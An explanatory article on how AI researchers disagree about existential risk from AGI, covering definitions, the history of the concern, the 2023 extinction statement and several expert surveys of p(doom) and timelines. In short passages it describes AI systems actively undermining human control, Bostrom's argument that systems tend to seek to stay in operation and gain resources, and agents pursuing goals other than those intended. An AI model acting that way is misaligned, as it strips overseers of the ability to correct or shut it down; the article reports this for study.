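# How AI researchers differ on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and what ethical guidelines and safety practices are meant to do about them

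## What the disagreement is about and who counts as an expert

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies are trying to build it. AI researchers disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction, how soon that might happen, and what anyone should do about it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it close to zero. Eminent researchers are also divided. LeCun shared the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, for work on neural networks, the technology behind current AI systems. He shared it with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both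 warn that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation.

Bengio also chairs an international review of the evidence, which governments set up after a summit in 2023. Its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), reports that some experts find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

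### The terms

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from vocabulary. The term "AGI" causes the most confusion, because survey respondents need a milestone they can put a date on, and each survey has used a different one.

Field asked about systems "better at STEM research than the best human scientists" (STEM is science, technology, engineering and mathematics). For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked respondents in autumn 2023 when unaided machines would "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. A February 2026 poll of 59 attendees at a meeting on existential risk set the threshold at automating more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, again better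 and more cheaply than people.

A system that outdid every living physicist and biologist but could not wire a new house would count as AGI under Field's definition but not under Grace and colleagues'. Under the 90% definition, the answer would depend on how many jobs require manual work, and one respondent to the 2026 poll thought that more than a tenth do. Another would have given dates one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer work. A machine that could do everything, but at ten times a human wage, would meet Field's definition but not the other two.

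A claim that experts expect AGI by a given year means little without the wording of the question, because even definitions that look equivalent can produce very different answers. Grace and colleagues asked one group of respondents when machines would be able to carry out every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked a separate group the same about every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Yet the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching the first milestone by 2047 and the second by 2116. The researchers could not explain the gap. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after several concrete examples, such as surgeons and truck drivers, which may have changed how people thought about it.

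*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Many arguments about extinction concern superintelligence, with AGI as a stage on the way to it. The usual proposed route from AGI to superintelligence is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn.

*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. A person's *p(doom)* is, informally, the probability they assign to such an outcome from AI. Loss of power is harder to define than extinction. The 2026 poll asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment", and respondents interpreted "human disempowerment" differently, so two people who expected the same future could report different numbers. One respondent put extinction below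 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, but thought disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future in which human preferences kept a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone.

Researchers also distinguish between the ways a catastrophe might happen. *Misuse* is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, for instance to develop a biological weapon. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible. They also distinguish an active form, in which systems undermine human control, from a passive one, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control.

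*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. It can fail even when nobody means harm. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had rewarded reaching the coin and reaching that spot equally, and the agent had learned to reach the spot. Solving alignment would not remove the danger of misuse, because a system that does what its user intends will also help a user who intends harm. The two dangers also overlap, since someone could deliberately instruct a system to escape human control.

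### How the concern entered the field

People have worried about this for nearly as long as computers have existed. In 1951, Alan Turing warned that machines might come to think more intelligently than people. Even if people kept the machines subservient, perhaps by cutting the power at strategic moments, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

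The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the worry a more technical form. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argued that machines that learn may develop strategies nobody foresaw, faster than their programmers can follow. Wiener's example was a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win "on points" while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival. Half a century later, researchers called this a failure of alignment.

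I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of runaway improvement in 1965. In a passage reproduced in Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought someone would probably build one before the end of the twentieth century.

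Good supported building an ultraintelligent machine, although people now quote the passage as a warning. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the paper it comes from, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good (1962) had already considered who should own it. He wanted there eventually to be only one, controlled by the United Nations, because he feared that several machines would come into conflict.

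For decades few academic AI researchers pursued any of this. One small organisation that did was the Singularity Institute, later called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from Good's intelligence explosion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a much wider readership with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which he argued, among other things, that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models.

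### The extinction statement of May 2023

Two months later another nonprofit organisation, the Center for AI Safety, published the much shorter *Statement on AI Risk*, which reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

More than 350 people had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk by the day of its release, according to Roose's New York Times report, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists the writers of the standard textbook on AI, professors from Chinese universities, and scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Neither LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, nor Meta's other leaders had signed.

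Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the statement's single sentence was meant to unite people who disagreed about the nature of the risks and the remedies, and that a long list of proposed interventions would have diluted the message. The statement therefore gives no probability or date for extinction, no account of how it would happen, and no policy. In an interview on a programme carried by Michigan Public (2023), Scott Niekum, a robotics researcher who signed the statement, described worries ranging from near-term effects on minorities to long-term catastrophe.

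One signatory, the security specialist Bruce Schneier, wrote two days later in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that AI does not pose a risk of human extinction. Schneier had taken the sentence to mean that AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons and deserved similar effort, which seemed "a really low bar". Schneier was surprised by the headlines about extinction. This case may well have been unusual among the signatories, but it shows that one can infer little from a signature about a person's p(doom). A list of signatories also doesn't show how many of their colleagues would have refused to sign.

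### Likelihood, priority and action

Schneier's trouble came from treating three separate questions as one: how likely a catastrophe is, how much priority the danger deserves compared with everything else, and what people should do about it.

People can consider a risk unlikely and still give it high priority. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and some experts think loss of control merits attention mainly because the outcome would be so severe. With roughly eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Someone who accepts that calculation may still rank other problems higher because they are more urgent or easier to address.

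Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) take roughly that position in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, a reply to the statement. They grant that recent progress may have raised the probability of a rogue AI wiping out humanity. But they deny that this makes it a global priority, since a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and AI already causes harms that people could reduce now. They add that signatories who really expected existing systems or their immediate successors to kill everyone should be shutting down their data centres, and conclude that most signatories think the danger is some way off. However, a chief executive who believed that rivals would build the same system anyway could fear it in the near term and still keep the data centres running, which weakens the inference.

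People who agree on the danger can still disagree on the remedy. I. J. Good thought it essential to control the machine, and he wanted the machine built early. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the one-sentence statement about extinction and went on developing their models, but few people at the leading laboratories signed the March letter asking for a pause.

Survey questions sometimes mix these matters. Field sorts objections to AI safety work into "technical" ones, such as the belief that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and "priority" ones, such as the belief that AGI is too far away to worry about. Field counts the statement "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" as a priority objection, but a respondent could just as easily read it as a claim about likelihood. Field asks about action in a separate question on whether and how soon people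 should build AGI. The options are never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible.

### Four groups of experts

Reports of what "experts" believe about AI usually draw on one of four groups, which differ in what their members know and how they came to the subject.

Researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences are the easiest to survey, because the conferences list their names. Grace and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues in the previous year. An advantage of this group is that people qualify by publishing, whatever their views about catastrophe. They are experts in AI research, but Grace and colleagues caution that they may not be skilled at forecasting or know enough about the non-technical forces that shape AI's course. Most also specialise, and Yampolskiy, quoted by Field, compares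 them to software developers, who are not necessarily experts in cybersecurity.

Employees of frontier companies build the most capable AI models of their time, called frontier models, and can see what a system does before the public can. They also have money and careers at stake, which could push their stated opinions in either direction. An employee may play down a danger that threatens the product. Lazar and colleagues suspect that industry leaders instead exaggerate the danger, and argue that these leaders' proposals for regulating future rogue AI would cement the leaders' own power. Much of the evidence about this group comes from executives' public remarks and from open letters. Field's survey has an "industry" category, but it includes any engineer or researcher working on AI at any company.

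AI safety specialists study alignment and loss of control, and know the arguments best. They are also the most strongly self-selected of the four groups, since people who think the danger is negligible have little reason to make a career of studying it. Surveys of them tend to use small samples drawn from a few networks. Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, and the organisers of the 2026 poll warned that their respondents were likely to lean towards concern.

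Scholars of AI ethics and policy include philosophers, lawyers and social scientists, as well as computer scientists who study what AI does to people and institutions. Lazar and Narayanan are both in this group. These scholars' expertise bears on how companies and governments use a technology, and therefore on misuse and who gains power. The large surveys mostly leave them out. Grace and colleagues, for instance, sampled six venues, which did not include the leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

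The boundaries between these groups are loose. Bengio is a conference author who now also works on safety. The Center for AI Safety sorted its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and it listed the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind as scientists but the chief executive of OpenAI among the others. Still, survey results can depend on which group is asked. Field asked respondents to rate their agreement, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6.

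## Surveys that ask researchers for probabilities

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the longest record of what conference authors expect. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time.

### What conference authors answered

In 2016 and 2022, Grace's team surveyed only authors from two machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, found email addresses for 20,066 authors, and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15%.

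Grace and colleagues asked every respondent to assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would exist at some point, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median respondent gave the worst outcome 5%, while 38% of respondents gave it at least 10% and one in ten gave it at least 25%.

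The team also asked each respondent a more direct question, chosen at random from a set of three. All three were about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and differed only in the cause or the deadline.

| Cause and deadline in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances", no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
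| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

In the bottom row, people asked about a catastrophe caused by human inability to control AI gave higher figures than people asked about AI catastrophe in general, as also happened the year before. This is inconsistent, because a catastrophe from loss of control is one kind of AI catastrophe and can't be more likely than AI catastrophe in general. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, suggested that the middle of the distribution is close to the divide between 5% and 10%, so a slightly different set of respondents can move the median from one to the other. That may explain the medians, but the means in 2023 also differ by 3.2 percentage points, which chance would seldom produce in samples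 this large. Respondents probably found the outcome easier to imagine when the question named a way it could happen.

On the long-run question, respondents gave the worst outcome a mean probability of only 9%, even though they were told to assume that very capable machines would exist, which should have raised the figure. They had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have lowered the probability they gave the worst one. Some respondents may also think that humanity could lose its power without the outcome being extremely bad.

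Many respondents were both worried and optimistic. Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good ones a chance of at least 5%. Polls about general optimism are therefore a poor guide to opinion on extinction. In a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors that Grace and colleagues cite, 72% were extremely or somewhat optimistic about where people would "land" with AI, but someone could give that answer with a p(doom) of either 1% or 20%.

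### How the median can be 5% and the mean 16%

In the 2023 survey, researchers' estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity varied far more than the 5% reported in headlines suggests.

Suppose ten people answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 5%. The mean, the sum of the answers divided by ten, is 16.3%. If the most worried person went from 70% to 100%, the mean would rise to 19.3% and the median would stay at 5%. Nobody can answer below zero, so low answers cluster together while high answers can spread out, which pulls the mean above the median.

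The mean and median also differ for dates. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which describes an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, reports the year by which respondents saw an even chance of human-level machines. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000 but none in the past.

The median describes a typical respondent, and a few careless or extreme answers can't move it much. The mean makes more sense for a reader who needs a single probability to act on and has no idea which of the ten people to trust. A one-in-ten chance that the person who answered 70% is right adds seven percentage points of risk by itself. Neither figure shows how far apart people are. In 2022, according to Grace, 48% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, and another 25% gave them no chance.

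### Changes since 2016

The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes has been 5% in every published round, while the median for extremely good outcomes fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that the median respondent in 2016 also gave 25% to a good outcome and 10% to a bad one.

ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The combined forecast for when machines will outdo people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Although the 2023 survey drew on more venues, this does not seem to explain the drop, since Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the two original conferences answered much like the others.

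Other teams have obtained similar results with different questions. In a 2019 survey, 524 machine-learning authors gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome. In 2022, 36% of 327 language-processing researchers agreed that AI systems' decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

The results of the 2024 round do not appear to be out. In October 2025, Grace described them as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* compared the answers of 241 language models with those of researchers, and still used the 2023 survey for the researchers' answers. The largest published sample of AI researchers on this question therefore predates three years of rapid progress.

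### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, collects more recent estimates from a panel it questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 experts the institute selected from industry, academia and elsewhere, including AI scientists, economists and policy researchers. The institute also puts many of the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

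In the panel's ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The panellists considered two possible worlds. In one, progress is slow and AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the other, progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates:

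| Progress in AI up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts on both sides reasoned that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. But some doubted that a disaster would reach the threshold, because smaller ones would alarm people into taking precautions. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size by 2100 from any cause, such as war or disease. The institute also calculated the share of the total risk that each panellist attributed to AI, and the median was about two-thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress.

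Combining these conditional estimates into one overall probability requires knowing how likely the panellists think each world is. In the first wave, the institute asked them to forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best match to reality at the end of 2030. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid one, and the institute initially presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a forecast share of votes is different from a probability, because an expert who was certain that 23% would choose "rapid" and one for whom 23% was only a best guess would have given the same answer. The institute corrected the wording of its report after readers pointed out the error.

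The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often had in mind errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about political harm. The median expert gave roughly a one-in-four chance, if progress is rapid, that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

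The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the survey's eighth wave, conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it will arrive by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year, under the same assumption, was 2047. Including the possibility that AGI does not arrive this century, the median expert's answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050.

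The institute also asked experts to rate AI on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a technology of the decade, electricity one of the century and agriculture one of the millennium. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely description of AI in 2040 had grown from 38% the previous summer to 53%. Among experts, 57.5% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

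### Safety leaders

The February 2026 poll of people attending a meeting on existential risk produced much higher figures. The 59 respondents were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Their median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

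This question did not mention AI, so the poll gives no direct estimate of AI's share of the probability, although most of the comments were about AI. One respondent thought complete extinction would be fairly hard to cause, and assigned most of the probability to indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses.

Respondents also expected AGI early, with a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance. The safety leaders' date is much earlier than the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's, and a more lenient definition cannot explain the gap, because the poll's threshold of 90% of jobs includes much physical work that the panel's definition leaves out. Respondents who gave earlier dates tended to give somewhat higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

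Selection surely accounts for part of the gap between 25% and the conference authors' 5%, because the organisers invited people who already work on existential risk. A critic thought that the guests came from only one of several intellectual circles in AI safety, and that widely read memos before the event had promoted concern about one of the dangers that attendees then ranked highly. That danger was a takeover by people who use AI, for instance to establish a permanent authoritarian state, and 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for preventing it. The group leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. One of the organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos. Either way, people in this group with a high p(doom) are not always worried mainly about misaligned AI.

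### The persuasion tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and existential risk in general. Participants made forecasts, explained them, and earned rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

Grace and colleagues quote these median estimates of the chance that AI will make humanity extinct by 2100: 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts, 2% among nuclear and biological specialists, and 4.75% among generalists in existential risk. The AI experts' median is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49% to 10%. But superforecasters and experts differed widely, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially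 change either side's views. The institute has since studied why such forecasters disagree.

Self-selection affected the tournament too. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement treats AI as a major threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This could explain some of the experts' greater pessimism, but it doesn't show which group is closer to the truth.

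In the panel's ninth wave, four years later, superforecasters thought an AI disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage was slightly more likely than the experts did, so they are not complacent about AI in general.

### Different questions about different events

These surveys collect probabilities for different events, and their results may differ because of the event, the deadline, the assumptions or the people surveyed.

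| Respondents | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference authors, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, after slow progress | 2100 | 2% |
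| Panel experts, 2026 | The same, after rapid progress | 2100 | 10% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | AI drives an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |

A disaster that killed a fifth of humanity would meet the panel's definition but would not be extinction. If AI systems took over all important decisions and nobody died, conference authors could count it as disempowerment, but it would not meet the panel's definition.

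The word "catastrophic" can also cover much less severe outcomes. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports on a late 2025 survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years if nothing changed. The survey defined catastrophic as more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). A wave of cybercrime could cross the financial threshold without threatening anyone's survival.

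### The objection that the questions are loaded

Some researchers who received the Expert Survey objected to its questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some told respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at everything, and he argued that almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that such vagueness draws attention away from urgent present problems.

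Grace replied that it is worth having at least one survey on whether AI researchers take existential risk seriously. AI Impacts adds that half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction.

The results count against parts of the criticism. Only the long-run question told respondents to assume very capable machines, and it produced the lowest mean of the four. Van Erven is right that the direct questions hardly describe a mechanism, but the version that named one, loss of control, produced higher answers. The vagueness does make the answers hard to interpret. AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows how much of the typical 5% refers to literal extinction and how much to disempowerment, so "researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" is an inaccurate summary. Several respondents wrote in about dangers other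 than extinction, and in Grace's experience AI researchers more often worry about those.

Critics have also pointed to the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because Open Philanthropy in particular supports effective altruism. Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team had little reason to please anyone, and that much of the survey's funding went to paying respondents $50 each to reduce bias. The questions and anonymised answers are public, so a reader who distrusts the team can at least check those.

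### The people who did not answer

About 85% of the researchers the team contacted in 2023 did not take the survey. If people who worry about AI were more likely to respond, the results would overstate the field's concern, a problem called non-response bias.

The team tried to prevent selection bias by describing the subject in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. People who opened the survey could see three pages of questions before they had to answer, and only the third mentioned extinction. About 15% left without answering, but 95% of those who started reached the end, so few people can have quit because they objected to the later questions. The response rate was also ordinary for a survey of this size. A comparable University College London survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a 4% response rate.

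The best check for selection bias looks at respondents who had barely thought about the subject, since interest in it gave them little reason to take part. Among those who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, AI Impacts found the same median of 5%. People already worried about AI therefore don't account for the median. They may have raised the mean and the share of high answers, because respondents who had thought more about the risks gave extremely bad outcomes higher probabilities. However, the check relies on the respondents with the least considered opinions.

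Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate, and those who did expected less extreme results, both good and bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, but those who did gave higher median risks, so the estimates would have been higher if more of them had responded.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the survey invitation because she rarely answers strangers who ask her to do more work. She told Scientific American that busy senior people might have skipped the survey for the same reason, and that the team should have included conferences on AI ethics. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the estimates of those who answered.

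*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how strongly self-selection can affect a result. Before an event on the subject at Harvard, people who had chosen to attend answered nearly the same question with a mean of 50.5%. The wording was slightly different and the survey took place later, but neither difference seems likely to account for most of the gap between 50.5% and 16.2%.

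### Whether researchers can forecast this at all

Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyse the risks carefully before they answer. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects to all p(doom) figures because they sound scientific and lend authority to a claim that has no data behind it. Nobody has observed many civilisations building AGI, so there is no known frequency to check such a number against.

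Grace and colleagues accept much of this. They note that when people disagree this widely, most of them must be far from the truth. Irrelevant details of wording also changed the answers. Respondents asked to name the year in which machines would have an even chance of outdoing people at every task gave one 17 years away. Others were asked for probabilities for fixed years, and their answers put the even chance 34 years away.

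Some of the forecasts already look too slow. The 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, which puts the mathematics in the 2040s at the earliest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2025 round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a quarter of the experts gave AI no more than a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical questions, by 2040. In September 2026, as Live Science reported, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow. This is evidence that many experts underestimate how fast AI will improve. It does not show that they underestimate the risk of extinction, which depends on much besides capability. But it makes the panel's "slow" world, in which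 AI rarely solves difficult problems in 2030, less plausible, which is a reason to give more weight to the higher estimates for rapid progress.

Short-term records have not settled whether superforecasters or specialists deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Skill at forecasting over three years also may not carry over to an unprecedented event several decades away.

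A test that the institute ran alongside the tournament gives reason to doubt the numbers themselves. When people answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When the institute instead gave respondents examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

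The people who took this test were college graduates in a public survey, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States, according to a post Bridget Williams wrote with the institute. They were not AI researchers or superforecasters. AI researchers work with numbers all the time and might be less easily swayed, but that is a guess until somebody tests them. The institute also changed the answer format and the examples at the same time, so the result does not show which mattered more. It also does not show that the lower figure is more accurate, because a list of very rare events may lead people to answer too low, just as a percentage scale may lead them to answer too high.

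AI Impacts doubts that respondents who answered "5%" in the Expert Survey meant one in a million, because someone with such a tiny probability in mind would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. Many others answered 10%, 20% or 50%, which are hard to read as attempts to express a tiny number. This argument is good for the upper half of the distribution, but weaker for respondents who think of extinction as "possible but unlikely" and have no particular number in mind. They might choose 5% on one scale and one in a million on the other.

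Grace defends the survey for two reasons that do not depend on its exact figures. The answers disprove the earlier claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Governments must also decide whether to speed up or regulate a technology before reliable models exist, and either decision relies on somebody's guess. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates that call for closer analysis of the danger. This puts Grace close to Dietterich, who wants funders to pay for a careful assessment of each risk and benefit.

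## Surveys that ask researchers about their worries and priorities

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asks researchers how likely a catastrophe is. In summer 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked a more open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% of the answers concerned human extinction or a similar catastrophe. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate about AI, and that most researchers have more ordinary concerns.

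### How the UCL team found its respondents

The team started from 43,325 articles posted between January 2020 and February 2024 on arXiv, a website where scientists share papers before peer review, in its sections on artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language processing. These articles had 165,226 authors. The team randomly selected 99,516 authors, emailed them an invitation and two reminders without offering payment, and analysed 4,260 responses.

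Respondents worked in 92 countries, with a quarter in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China. More than three-quarters worked at universities or research organisations. The group is broader than the conference authors in the Expert Survey because it includes scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study how AI affects society.

### What worries them most

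The open question drew 3,718 answers. One researcher read a tenth of them and sorted them into 65 categories, which the team then revised and applied to the rest. An answer could fall into up to three categories. The table lists the eight most common worries, followed by the categories closest to a loss of control over AI.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, by criminals or members of the public | 10.6% |
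| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI, such as superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Safety, without further detail | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment of people through automation | 1.0% |

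No category has much more than a tenth of the answers, so a worry's rank depends heavily on how finely the team divided the subject. O'Donovan and colleagues combine malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, and find that nearly 25% of answers mention at least one of them. Combining existential risk with alignment and control gives at most 7.4%, about the same as jobs. Adding the last three rows of the table raises the maximum to 12%, although some of those answers are too vague to interpret, such as one that reads only, "I think the most interesting one is AGI."

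Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but cautions that the 3% figure leaves out a larger group who worried about controlling future AI. Karanam also acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

The categories also group worries by cause, regardless of severity. Someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to start a pandemic would presumably be counted under malicious use, along with someone who feared fraud. Karanam found that few of the people who mentioned misuse said what kind they meant, so nobody can tell how many were thinking of mass deaths. At least one was not, a respondent who dismissed the idea of a superintelligent machine going rogue and worried instead about people using much less intelligent AI for their own benefit.

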